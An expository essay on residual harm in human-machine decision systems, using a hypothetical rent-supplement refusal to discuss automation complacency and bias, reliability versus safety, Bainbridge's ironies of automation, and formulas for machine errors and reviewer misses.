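# Residual harm in reliable human-machine decision systems, and why operators may not notice it

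## What residual harm is, and why reliability does not exclude it

A human-machine decision system consists of a machine that makes or proposes decisions and the people who use, check or supervise it. Welfare offices, tax authorities, health insurers and child protection agencies run such systems. Even when nearly all of their decisions are correct, some of the people they decide about may still be harmed. A working definition of residual harm is the harm that remains despite the machine's accuracy and the human check. The people who run the system often cannot see this harm.

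In this hypothetical case, a city pays a rent supplement to tenants who earn less than 1,400 euros a month. An office cleaner who earns 1,260 euros applies. The city's software wrongly puts her income at 1,460 euros, proposes a refusal and sends the file to a caseworker. He sees an income above the limit and a draft letter much like the thirty others he has read since lunch, and approves the refusal. The woman assumes the city has applied its rules correctly, so she borrows from her sister to pay the rent and never appeals. The city's monthly report counts her application as decided on time.

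The caseworker is the operator, the person who uses, reviews or supervises the machine's outputs. The output he saw was a silent error, which is a wrong output that triggers no alarm and looks like a correct one. An income of minus 40,000 euros would have been a loud error. He could have overridden the output. An override is any decision by an operator to depart from the machine's output, whether or not the decision is correct. For example, a caseworker who grants the supplement to somebody who really does earn 1,460 euros has wrongly overridden the machine.

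We can call the refusal wrong only if we know the ground truth, which is the correct answer in a case. Both machine and operator are scored against it. In the cleaner's case, the ground truth is 1,260 euros and a grant. The reader knows this because the case is invented, but the city does not. Two measures depend on ground truth. Prevalence is how often the thing that reviewers look for, here an error, occurs among the cases they review. If five of every thousand proposed refusals are wrong, the prevalence of errors is 0.5 percent. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors that the human check finds and corrects. If it corrects three of those five, the catch rate is 60 percent. An office without ground truth can compute neither measure. It can count overrides, but a low count, which looks like good news, could result either from a machine that is almost always right or from caseworkers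 who have stopped checking.

### Complacency, bias and the mistakes they lead to

The caseworker may have approved the letter without opening the payslip. Perhaps he used to check the payslip in every file but stopped after finding for months that the software had read it correctly. This would be automation complacency, which means checking a machine less than its error rate and the stakes warrant because it has usually been right. Or he may have opened the payslip, read 1,260, and concluded that the software had used information he didn't have. This would be automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or relying on the absence of a warning, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong.

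Complacency is a pattern over many files and can exist even on a day when the machine makes no mistakes, whereas bias shows only in particular decisions where the machine is wrong. Complacency is also defined relative to how much checking is warranted, so one missed error does not prove it. A caseworker who checks a sensible sample of files will still miss some errors in the files they don't check.

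Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, sorts mistakes by what the machine did. People make an error of omission when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. They make an error of commission when they follow the aid's directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The caseworker's approval was an error of commission. If the city had instead used software that flags doubtful refusals for review and sends out the rest, the software might not have flagged the cleaner's file, and nobody would have opened it. That would have been an error of omission. In one of Skitka's experiments, students with a monitoring aid did better overall than students without one, but missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce. Anybody who looked only at the overall results would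 have correctly seen an improvement but not the additional misses.

Researchers disagree about how the two pairs of terms relate. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Under the definitions above, complacency can also lead an operator to accept wrong advice, as when a caseworker who no longer opens payslips approves it. Parasuraman and Manzey, in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), note that researchers had typically treated the two phenomena separately, and propose explaining both in terms of attention. They find complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. The difference between complacency and automation bias has some practical importance, because a caseworker who never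 opens the payslip may simply need more time per file, while more time will do little for one who opens it and defers to the software anyway.

### Reliability and safety

In most offices, even a tireless reviewer will check the machine against its specification. Reliability is the share of cases in which a system follows its specification. If the city's software handles 998 of 1,000 files as specified, it is 99.8 percent reliable, even if the specification is unlawful.

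System safety engineers, who study accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and similar systems, have long argued about how much such a number shows. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2016) defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, which are events involving an unplanned and unacceptable loss. Neither property implies the other. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced spurious signals when they deployed, as the engineers knew they would. The software interpreted the signals as a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the engines too early. The spacecraft crashed even though the legs and the software had both worked.

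Even a system that is reliable as a whole, and not just in its parts, can be unsafe. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that very reliably makes chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. She distinguishes requirements, which come from the mission (making chemicals), from constraints on how the organisation may pursue it (not poisoning anyone). The city's requirement is to decide each application on time and by the programmed rules. One constraint is that nobody entitled to the supplement should go without it, but the monthly report does not measure this.

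Writing the constraint into the specification would make a wrongful refusal count as a failure, so the reliability figure would cover it. This helps, but it has two limits. First, somebody must already have thought of the ways in which an entitled person might be refused. Leveson writes in a column for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that testing can show that software is consistent with its requirements, but not whether the requirements are flawed. Second, reliability is a rate. If a system meets a perfect specification in 99.8 percent of cases, two people in every thousand still receive a decision that departs from it.

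Unreliable behaviour can also be safer than reliable behaviour. *Engineering a Safer World* describes operators who prevented accidents by ignoring the prescribed procedure. It also describes operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant whose accident happened because they followed it. A caseworker who broke the office's rules to telephone the cleaner would be unreliable under his instructions, but he might have found the 1,260 euros.

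Most of Leveson's cases involve physical harm, which a refused supplement does not directly cause, but her notion of loss also includes financial loss. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies her argument to public services, with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal among his examples. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he objects that technical work on AI safety mostly improves the reliability of model outputs in the hope that this is a good proxy for safety, when in malicious hands a system may work perfectly and reliably marginalise a group of people. The same reasoning applies here, even without malice. But the harm is harder to notice than a spacecraft crash, because nobody at the city knows about the loan from the sister.

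### Four routes to the same refusal

The figure of 1,460 euros could have reached the caseworker's screen in at least four ways, and the letter to the cleaner would have been the same in each case.

**Scattered errors** can affect any applicant. The software misreads a digit in about one of every several hundred scanned payslips, turning 1,260 into 1,460, for example. The caseworker could catch this error in a minute by opening the scan in the file, but he doesn't know which file to check. Correcting it helps one applicant but tells him almost nothing about where the next misread digit will be.

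**Errors can be concentrated in an unusual group.** Suppose the software reads all payslips correctly except those from cleaning firms, which include 200 euros of holiday money in the total and also print it on a separate line. The software adds it twice. If cleaners make up one applicant in a hundred, the software can get every cleaner's income wrong and still be right about 99 percent of applicants. A caseworker who knows how to read such a payslip could spot the double count, but he could not see the pattern from one file, because the previous cleaner's application went to a colleague. He would probably take it for an isolated mistake, correct it and move on, and the software would make the same mistake with the next cleaner.

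**Wrong input data.** This time the file holds no payslip. The software takes incomes from a national register, which still lists a Saturday job, worth 200 euros a month, that the woman gave up in the spring. The software adds the incomes correctly. If the caseworker looks her up, he uses the same register and finds the same 1,460 euros, so this is not an independent check. To find the error, he would have to ask her or her former employer. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical scenario for Avola, a rule engine that encodes welfare law and advises caseworkers in a Dutch municipality on eligibility. A record is out of date, the caseworker trusts the tool because it merely "implements the law", and an eligible citizen loses the benefit. A member of an ombudsman's staff had raised outdated records as a possible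 problem.

**A wrong rule applied correctly.** The cleaner's employer also pays 200 euros a month towards her travel. The law, in this version, does not count travel money as income, but the city's specification does. This time the caseworker can see the wage, the travel money and the sum, but if he redoes the calculation by the manual, he will also get 1,460, because the manual contains the same mistake. To find it, he would have to doubt the manual and read the statute. If the office treats its manual as the ground truth, the software scores 100 percent, and the office records an error when a caseworker grants the supplement. Making the software more reliable would only increase the number of people harmed by the rule.

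Leveson regards flawed requirements as the main danger by far. She writes in Communications of the ACM that none of the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen over 40 years involved a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. Dobbe argues that such flaws should also be expected when an agency buys its software from a contractor, because the people who know the domain then communicate less directly with the people who write the code, and requirements get lost. But the accidents Leveson counts were all serious enough for somebody to investigate. A misread digit in a benefits file will hardly ever be investigated, so we cannot use her count to estimate how wrongful refusals in a welfare office divide among the four routes.

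### Where noticing can fail

Harm that the caseworker misses may still appear in the organisation's statistics or in complaints and appeals. It stays unnoticed when none of these reveals it.

Dobbe, following Leveson, lists four things a controller needs, whether it is a person or a program: a goal that includes the safety constraints, the power to act, a way to observe the state of the process, and a model of how the process behaves. The caseworker has the power to act, but he sees only the file and never hears what became of the woman. He may also have reasons to agree. In the study by de Troya and colleagues, a legal adviser from a civil society organisation suspected that caseworkers short of time might avoid disagreeing with Avola if they had to justify disagreement, but not agreement, in writing for quality staff to inspect.

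The organisation sees decisions in bulk, so it ought to be able to see a pattern among cleaners. But Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, argue that the usual means of supervision weaken once machines decide. Auditors are used to asking staff to explain their decisions, but a machine may leave no record of its reasons, and the rules it has derived from data may be unreadable. They write mainly about systems that replace front-line staff, so keeping a caseworker narrows the gap if he can give a reason for the decision beyond the software's proposal. They also concede that an organisation can be unaware of problems in decisions made entirely by people unless it measures those decisions.

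The Dutch municipality seems not to have measured Avola's errors. In its fundamental rights assessment of the tool, the answer to a question about error metrics was that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". That may be true, but nobody can check it without a count. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may have evaluated the tool rigorously and that the form may simply not report it, and they found no evidence of rights violations in the document.

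Complaints in that municipality go to the relevant department and then to the caseworker responsible for the case. De Troya and colleagues reason that if staff settle complaints one at a time and nobody adds them up, a systematic error will go unnoticed, so nobody will file a change request and the developer will not correct the tool. They built these scenarios from documents, interviews and workshops with eight participants, and did not observe the losses they describe or establish that staff had missed such an error.

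Someone also has to suspect a mistake before complaining. If the city's letter tells the cleaner only that her income exceeds the limit, she has little information to judge whether that is right. If it lists the parts of the 1,460 euros, she is better placed than anyone at the city to catch the misread digit, the doubled holiday money or the Saturday job she no longer has. She would not see the travel money as a mistake unless she knew the law. And if the city estimates its error rate from overrides and successful appeals, as an office without ground truth is likely to do, it counts a refusal that neither the caseworker nor the applicant disputes as correct.

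## The argument that a reliable machine weakens its human check

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have argued for more than forty years that people who check a very reliable machine find a smaller share of the errors it still makes. If a city bought better software, so that one refusal in 2,000 was wrong instead of one in 200, fewer tenants would wrongly go without the supplement. But if the researchers are right, caseworkers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, which would offset some of the benefit.

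### Bainbridge's ironies

The argument goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. It begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much of the operator's work as possible. But designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of problems once the plant is running. The operator also keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and these may be an arbitrary collection. Usually the operator has to check that the automatic system is working correctly and take over when it isn't.

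Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. When an experienced plant operator changes a setting, he makes few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. A novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After a long period of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. His knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

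Experiments on vigilance (sustained attention to rare events) had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can replace the watcher, but somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A caseworker could likewise tick a box to confirm that he has checked an income without taking in the figure.

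Bainbridge then describes an irony she considers more serious. The company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, but the operator must judge whether the machine is doing the job well, a task she calls impossible. If rules can fully specify a decision, a computer can apply them faster and to more factors than a person can, so nobody can check each step as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate for these decisions, it is unclear why the operator's judgement should prevail when the two disagree.

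These problems get worse as the system becomes more successful. Operators of a system that rarely needs them get almost none of the practice that daily alarms would give them, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. An automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until nobody can bring the process back under control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

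Some of this applies only weakly to a welfare office. Bainbridge wrote about processes that keep moving while the operator thinks, and she grants that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The caseworker can put the cleaner's application aside, telephone her employer and decide tomorrow, unless his managers allow him only four minutes per file. Whether his task is impossible depends on why the city bought the software. If the city bought it to add up incomes faster, he may still judge any single file better than the software when he has the payslip and ten minutes. If it bought a model that predicts from hundreds of variables which tenants will fall into arrears, he has no calculation he could redo. The loss of knowledge applies in both cases. A caseworker who hasn't worked out an income himself for three years may no longer remember that cleaning firms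 print holiday money twice.

### Four problems in one

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) apply Bainbridge's argument to decisions based on machine learning, software that derives its rules from data. They use the term "control problem" for the way people who supervise a reliable automatic system tend to become complacent, rely on it too much or doubt themselves too readily. They separate four difficulties that Bainbridge had treated together.

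The capacity problem is that people often cannot follow what the machine does. In high-frequency trading, for example, the software may make many more trades while a supervisor is still diagnosing a fault, and some of those trades may exploit the same fault. The attentional problem is the decline found in the vigilance experiments. Grier et al. (2003) attribute it to the limits of effortful attention and reject the idea that watchers become mindless. A caseworker who misses an error in the thirty-first letter of the afternoon may be worn out from concentrating rather than bored. Grier et al. also note that 2 to 5 percent of the events in a typical laboratory task need reporting, and that the proportion may be lower outside the laboratory. In the city's office, it would be 0.5 percent even with the old software.

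Zerilli and colleagues write mostly about the attitudinal problem, which Bainbridge mentions only briefly. The operator comes to assume that the machine doesn't fail, so he stops looking. They treat this as a problem of attitude even though complacency appears mainly where other tasks compete with monitoring, because they think an operator lets other tasks draw him away only if he already believes he can leave the machine alone. They add that the effect disappears when he considers the machine unreliable. Institutions can hold the same belief. Zerilli and colleagues cite a report by the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, about a risk assessment system in Washington, D.C., that was used for 14 years before anyone successfully challenged it in court. The institute attributed this to a long-held assumption that somebody had rigorously validated the system.

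The currency problem is the loss of skill. Zerilli and colleagues point out that the four problems affect each other. For instance, somebody who cannot follow a calculation has more reason to take the result on trust. It still helps to distinguish the problems, because a remedy for one may not fix another. A rest break may restore a caseworker's attention and regular practice may preserve his skill, but neither would let him follow a model with hundreds of variables.

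Experience does not seem to protect people from complacency. Zerilli and colleagues conclude from research on aviation, shipping, driving and industry that complacency affects experts as much as novices and that training does little to prevent it. The philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

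### Three ways round the problem

Zerilli and colleagues argue that complacency results from machines that are highly reliable but imperfect. They sketch the argument with two curves. The first shows complacency becoming more common as reliability rises. The second shows the danger from complacency, which is small with a poor machine because people check it, and grows as the machine improves. Near perfect reliability, the danger falls to practically zero because there are almost no errors left for people to miss. Since they believe that nothing directly cures complacency, they propose three ways to avoid the middle range of reliability, where it is dangerous.

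An organisation can counter complacency by using a less reliable tool. They recommend this only where the tool has information that people lack, or can process information in ways people can't. A model that estimates from large databases whether a prisoner will reoffend might help a judge even though it is often wrong, as long as the judge still thinks about the case. They urge great caution and warn that complacency may return unnoticed as such a tool improves.

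But people don't always check a machine that they know to be unreliable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* recounts how the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft in the 2003 Iraq War, killing three aircrew. Investigators found that the operators had followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. People can also limit their distrust to the function they have seen fail. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced missed alarms during training later relied less on the alarms, but they were just as complacent about the diagnoses as participants who had only been told about possible failures. A caseworker who has learned that the software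 misreads payslips might likewise go on trusting its register data.

Zerilli and colleagues count planted errors as a version of the less reliable tool, because such errors make a good machine seem worse than it is. They consider the method promising. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because the operator would then stop trusting it. She mentions a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

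The second option is to split the task, giving the machine only the parts of a decision that it handles almost perfectly and leaving the rest to people, who have something absorbing to do. Ideally, people don't interfere with the machine's part and may not even see its output. Zerilli and colleagues also recommend that people and machines hand work back and forth where both can do it about equally well, which would keep people in practice.

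Their main example is New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which runs a compulsory insurance scheme for personal injuries. It receives about 2 million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. In 2018 it planned to let software approve the simple ones. The software checks whether the form is complete and searches the description for words that match a known type of accident, such as a fall or a rugby injury. A statistical model based on 12 million earlier claims then estimates the probability that the corporation should accept the claim. If the estimate is high enough, the software approves the claim. If not, another model rates the claim's complexity, and the software approves it if the rating is low. The software cannot decline a claim, and it sends all the others to staff, including any that fail an earlier check.

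This division is clever because the software can only make mistaken approvals, which cost the scheme some money, and only a person can wrongly refuse an injured claimant. But by the figures above, the corporation declines some 80,000 claims a year, and the design does little to improve those decisions. It could even make them slightly worse, because staff would now see mainly claims that the software had not approved and might start to count that against the claimant. Zerilli and colleagues wrote before the launch, so they could not report whether this happened.

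### Does the danger vanish near perfect reliability?

The remaining option is to wait until the machine is better than people and nearly perfect. Zerilli and colleagues have good reasons to think that complacency no longer matters at that point. Hardly any driver supervises an automatic gearbox, and roads would not be safer if more drivers did. For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues also require the machine to make considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert.

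For the average case this seems right. But suppose that a scheme with 2 million claims a year let its software refuse people as well, and that the software was right 99.99 percent of the time. A claimant would face a one in ten thousand chance of a wrong decision, probably much lower than with a busy clerk, but the scheme would still make 200 wrong decisions a year. It can correct the ones it hears about and tolerate the rest if they concern the bill for a few stitches, but if some of them stop the income of people with spinal injuries, it matters a great deal to those people whether anybody still reads the files properly.

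Errors also differ in how much harm they do, so total harm can rise while the error rate falls. If clerks wrongly decided one claim in a hundred, mostly small ones, at an average cost to the claimant of 50 dollars, their 20,000 errors would do a million dollars of harm. If each of the software's 200 errors cost the claimant 10,000 dollars, the software would be a hundred times as reliable and do twice as much harm. These figures are invented, and different costs per error could favour the software, but the reliability figure would be the same either way. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, make a similar point about tools that assist people. A tool that prevents mistakes in common cases but causes a few more in rare, difficult ones may be beneficial overall, unless mistakes in the difficult cases have much worse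 consequences.

A more basic difficulty is that Zerilli and colleagues treat "near perfect" and "better than human" as one threshold. They mention software that predicted rulings of the US Supreme Court with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a group of 83 legal experts. The software did better than the experts but was still wrong in one case out of four. A supervisor who does worse than the machine overall still has something to add if he can recognise cases in which it is wrong. A caseworker who makes ten times as many mistakes in arithmetic as the software can still see that it has added a cleaner's holiday money twice. The harm done by a supervisor's complacency depends on how many of the machine's errors he would otherwise have found, which a comparison of average accuracy doesn't measure.

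An office would also need to know that its machine had crossed the threshold. A driver notices when a gearbox fails, but perhaps nobody notices when software wrongly refuses a claim, so the office would have to establish the correct answer in a random sample of cases. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one decision in 10,000 is wrong, it would need about 30,000 such cases without an error. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a sample of that size would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time. Even then, the office would know little about the error rate for a small group, such as cleaners, who might make up only 300 of those cases.

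So the claim is plausible for devices whose failures are obvious, and for decisions where each error does little harm or is easy to reverse. When an office handles many cases and its errors are rare but severe and give no sign, the danger to each person is smaller, but some danger remains across the office as a whole.

### Would an ideal monitor have missed it too?

Suppose the caseworker now opens one payslip in fifty, and the cleaner's is not among them. Moray and Inagaki, two human factors researchers, would object to calling him complacent on that evidence. Someone who divides limited attention in the best possible way looks most often at the things that go wrong most often, and so rarely checks a very reliable machine. When that machine fails, even this ideal monitor will probably be looking elsewhere. Calling the caseworker complacent then blames him for following a good strategy. In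 a passage from 2000, quoted in *Complacency*, a page by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they add that so-called complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

A small calculation shows how strong the objection is. Checking a file is worthwhile if

*p × q × L > c*

where *p* is the chance that the proposed refusal is wrong, *q* the chance that the check finds the error, *L* the loss that a correction prevents, and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs the tenant 3,000 euros, a check finds 60 percent of errors, and two minutes of the caseworker's time cost 1.50 euros. With the old software, where one refusal in 200 is wrong, a check prevents 9 euros of loss on average, so he should check every file. With the new software it prevents 90 cents, and he should not. An ideal caseworker would stop opening most payslips once the city had installed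 the better software, and the errors that remained would go through. (How the improvement in the machine and the loss of checking balance out overall is a separate calculation.)

The same formula also shows where the objection is weak. If a refusal means that a tenant loses her flat, *L* might be 30,000 euros, and the caseworker should check every file even with the new software. But if the city counts only its own expenses, *L* is the cost of handling the occasional successful appeal, and checking would hardly ever be worthwhile, however bad the software. A caseworker who follows the city's incentives perfectly may therefore check far too little from the tenant's point of view. He also can't know *p* without checking. If he stops altogether, he won't notice when an update makes the software worse, so an ideal monitor would keep checking a random sample.

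SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an entry in an aviation safety reference work, describes critics' objections to the term. They argue that before calling an operator complacent, an observer would have to show that the operator looked at something less often than was optimal in the circumstances, and that this optimum is very hard to define rigorously. A missed signal is not enough evidence, because detection also depends on how clearly the signal stands out and how much evidence people require before they act. The critics also complain that "complacency" often merely replaces one label, such as "human error", with another.

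*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes an attempt to calculate the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention. The results don't fully support either side. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which contradicts the idea that an ideal monitor would neglect a reliable machine. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, people with constantly and highly reliable automation had monitored it in a way that incurred a higher penalty. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the researchers considered inconsistent with complacency. The best strategy presumably depends on the penalties the modellers chose, so one shouldn't apply it to other settings,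 such as a welfare office.

A list of missed errors alone does little to settle whether operators are complacent. Those who say they are would have to record how often operators check, then show that operators check less than the error rate, the stakes and their other duties warrant. Those who think operators monitor rationally would have to show that operators adjust as an ideal monitor would, checking more when the stakes rise and resuming checks soon after the machine gets worse. Those who defend this view should also say whose losses they count.

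Complacency may also depend less on the operator's attitude than Zerilli and colleagues assume. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a computer model, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the basic complacency effect and the effects of varying the machine's reliability and periodically returning control to the operator. Self-satisfaction can't explain these results, because the model has none. This suggests that ordinary learning might be enough to produce complacency, though it doesn't prove that people work the same way.

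It may be more useful to ask whether an operator misjudged the risk or accepted it, two possibilities that Gemma Innes-Jones proposes in place of the word "complacency" in a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance. A caseworker who believes that the software never errs needs to see its error rate. Another may know the rate but check little because his managers count only closed files. He already has the information, so his managers would have to count something else. Both caseworkers approve the cleaner's refusal, so the distinction makes no difference to her.

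### Errors without complacency

Moray and Inagaki dispute whether rare checking deserves blame. Alberdi and colleagues go further and argue that people can make worse decisions with a computer than without one even if they check as carefully as before. They reached this view by studying breast cancer screening in which software marked suspicious areas on X-ray images. The designers meant the marks only to draw attention to areas the person reading the images might overlook. The reader alone decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Earlier studies had found that such software helped or made no difference on average. Alberdi and colleagues found that it reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased some readers' errors on other cases. Some of the harm occurred even though readers said they mistrusted the tool.

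They describe several mechanisms that could produce such errors. A sensitive tool usually also marks many harmless areas, and readers spend time working out why each mark is there. They may then be too rushed or overloaded to finish searching the image, even though they aren't relying on the tool. If obviously false marks surround a correct one, a reader may trust the tool too little, dismiss the whole cluster and miss a cancer that the software found. Readers who are very uncertain about an image and have no better source of information may also lean on the tool despite distrusting it, much as the Patriot operators did.

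A raised threshold is perhaps the hardest of these mechanisms to notice. Screening programmes can recall only so many women, so if the software leads to more recalls, readers have to become stricter elsewhere. A reasonable reader would be stricter about faint signs that the software has not marked. She considers such a sign and decides that it is not enough, though without the software she might have recalled the woman to be safe. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance", because it is consistent with rational decision-making. The reader may miss fewer cancers overall and still miss some that she would have found without the software.

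The same could happen in the city's office. Suppose new software flags doubtful refusals, and caseworkers have time to reopen only twenty files a week. They used to pick these files themselves, and a caseworker who had once worked for a cleaning firm often picked cleaners' files. Now flagged files fill most of the twenty places, so he reopens an unflagged one only if something looks badly wrong. The office corrects more wrongful refusals than before, but fewer of those that affect cleaners. Alberdi and colleagues warn that a medical aid might similarly lower the risk for the average patient but raise it for the average patient of a certain age or ethnic group.

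They present the mechanisms as plausible conjectures and the list as incomplete, and most of their evidence comes from one medical task. To show that a raised threshold caused an error, a researcher would have to establish that the reader saw the sign and would have acted on it without the software; to show complacency, that the reader did not look properly. Both errors are recorded as "no recall", so records of decisions cannot distinguish them. Eye tracking might show where the reader looked, and giving the same images to comparable readers with and without the software would show whether it changed their decisions.

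A designer who blames complacency might require readers to record a provisional decision before they see the marks. According to Alberdi and colleagues, this could fail if the real cause is a raised threshold, and make matters worse if the extra step adds to the time pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies of their own field, which are training, procedures, design and more automation. They use "irony" for a solution that makes the problem bigger. The legal adviser in the study by de Troya and colleagues was worried about requiring written reasons for overriding Avola. This requirement could be an example, because it should make overrides more careful but might also discourage justified ones.

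## The arithmetic of machine errors and human misses

Better software prevents some wrongful refusals, but weaker checking lets others through. A short formula shows which effect is larger. Suppose the machine makes *n* decisions with an error rate of *e*. Reviewers catch a share *c* of its errors (the catch rate) and wrongly override a share *f* of its correct outputs. In the formula for whether a check is worthwhile, *c* stood for the cost of the check.

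A final decision can then be wrong for two reasons. The machine makes *ne* errors and reviewers miss the share 1 − *c* of them. It also produces *n*(1 − *e*) correct outputs, and reviewers spoil the share *f* of those. Together this gives

*wrong decisions = n[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f]*

The formula assumes that a decision has only two possible outcomes, such as grant or refuse, so changing a wrong decision makes it right. If caseworkers also set the amount granted, some of their corrections will be wrong, and these count as misses.

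Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, use the same formula for breast cancer screening, written in terms of probabilities. They first considered a model in which the software and the reader search an X-ray image separately and the reader then judges whatever either has found. They abandoned it because nobody could be sure that readers work this way. The formula doesn't need this assumption because *c* and *f* already include any influence of the machine on the person, good or bad.

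The catch rate depends on more than alertness. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists ways in which human review fails, including fatigue and automation bias, but also too little time to react, too little power to intervene and outputs that the reviewer can't understand. If a caseworker notices 70 percent of the errors, objects to 80 percent of those and succeeds in 90 percent of his objections, the catch rate *c* is only about 50 percent.

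### A better machine with a weaker check

This section uses invented figures for a million decisions. Suppose first that caseworkers never change a correct output to a wrong one, so *f* is zero. The old machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and caseworkers catch 80 percent of its errors. They correct 16,000 of the 20,000 errors and miss 4,000. A new machine halves the error rate to 1 percent, but the catch rate falls to 40 percent. Caseworkers now correct 4,000 of the 10,000 errors and miss 6,000, so 50 percent more people receive a wrong decision even though the machine makes half as many errors.

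The office's managers see only the corrections, which have fallen by three quarters, so they would probably conclude that the new machine is even better than the supplier promised.

The number of missed errors rises only if the share that people miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, the error rate halved while the share missed tripled from 20 to 60 percent. If the share missed had risen only to 40 percent, the office would have missed 4,000 errors, the same number as before. At 30 percent, it would have missed 3,000.

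The harm from less careful checking is also limited, because people can't miss more than all of the errors. Once a new machine makes fewer than 4,000 errors in a million decisions, it does better than the old machine with its careful reviewers, even if nobody reads a single file. The same is true of the city's new software. When one refusal in 200 was wrong and caseworkers caught 60 percent of the errors, 2,000 wrongful refusals per million got through. With one in 2,000 wrong, at most 500 can. So the city should want the new software even if its caseworkers stop checking, though they would then report none of these errors. The paradox is a danger mainly where the machine improves modestly and people used to check it well. If they caught only 20 percent of the errors before, the share they miss can rise only from 80 to 100 percent, so any machine with an error rate more than a fifth lower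 is a gain.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an extreme example of how abruptly a catch rate can fall, in which an AI model reviewed drafts written by AI. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that escaped as 10 hours, so checking every line saved time only if the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent. When the reviewer knew the true rate, it checked either nothing or everything in almost every review, and switched near the break-even point. Wherever it checked, it found every planted error. With such a reviewer, improving the drafts from 5 to 4 percent wrong could raise the error rate after review from almost zero to almost 4 percent, and skipping the checks would still take less total time by the instructions' figures. The experiment is no evidence about people, who may well reduce their checking more gradually.

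### Errors that reviewers add

Now suppose the machine is wrong in 1 percent of a million cases, and reviewers wrongly override 2 percent of its 990,000 correct outputs. The reviewers add 19,800 new errors, almost twice the machine's 10,000. Even if they caught every one of the machine's errors, there would be fewer wrong decisions without the reviewers.

Review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. With an error rate of 1 percent and a catch rate of 40 percent, *f* has to stay below about 0.4 percent. This limit falls as the machine improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to spoil. Strigini and colleagues point out that as long as reviewers treat the machine's correct outputs as they do now, no improvement to the machine can push the rate of wrong decisions below *f*. An office with a flawless machine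 and an *f* of 2 percent would still make 20,000 wrong decisions in a million. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a framework for human oversight, accordingly says that oversight should reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the machine.

Because correct outputs are so much more common than errors, overall accuracy can depend mostly on *f* and rise even when *c* falls. Suppose a new screen layout halves *f* from 2 to 1 percent and the catch rate from 80 to 40 percent, with the machine still wrong in 1 percent of cases. Wrong decisions fall from 21,800 to 15,900, so accuracy rises, but uncaught machine errors triple from 2,000 to 6,000. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 35,613 judgements from 416 people. With the kinds of assistance they tested, people corrected the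 AI's errors less often even when their overall accuracy rose.

To weight wrong decisions by severity, let *M* be the average loss from a machine error that reviewers miss and *W* the average loss from a wrong override:

*total loss = n[e(1 − c)M + (1 − e)fW]*

Suppose that all million outputs are proposed refusals, the machine is wrong in 1 percent of them, *c* is 40 percent and *f* is 2 percent. A missed error costs a tenant 3,000 euros. A wrong override gives the supplement to someone who isn't entitled to it, which costs the city 200 euros before it finds out. The review raises the number of wrong decisions from 10,000 to 25,800, but it is still worth having because it lowers the total loss from 30 million euros to about 22 million.

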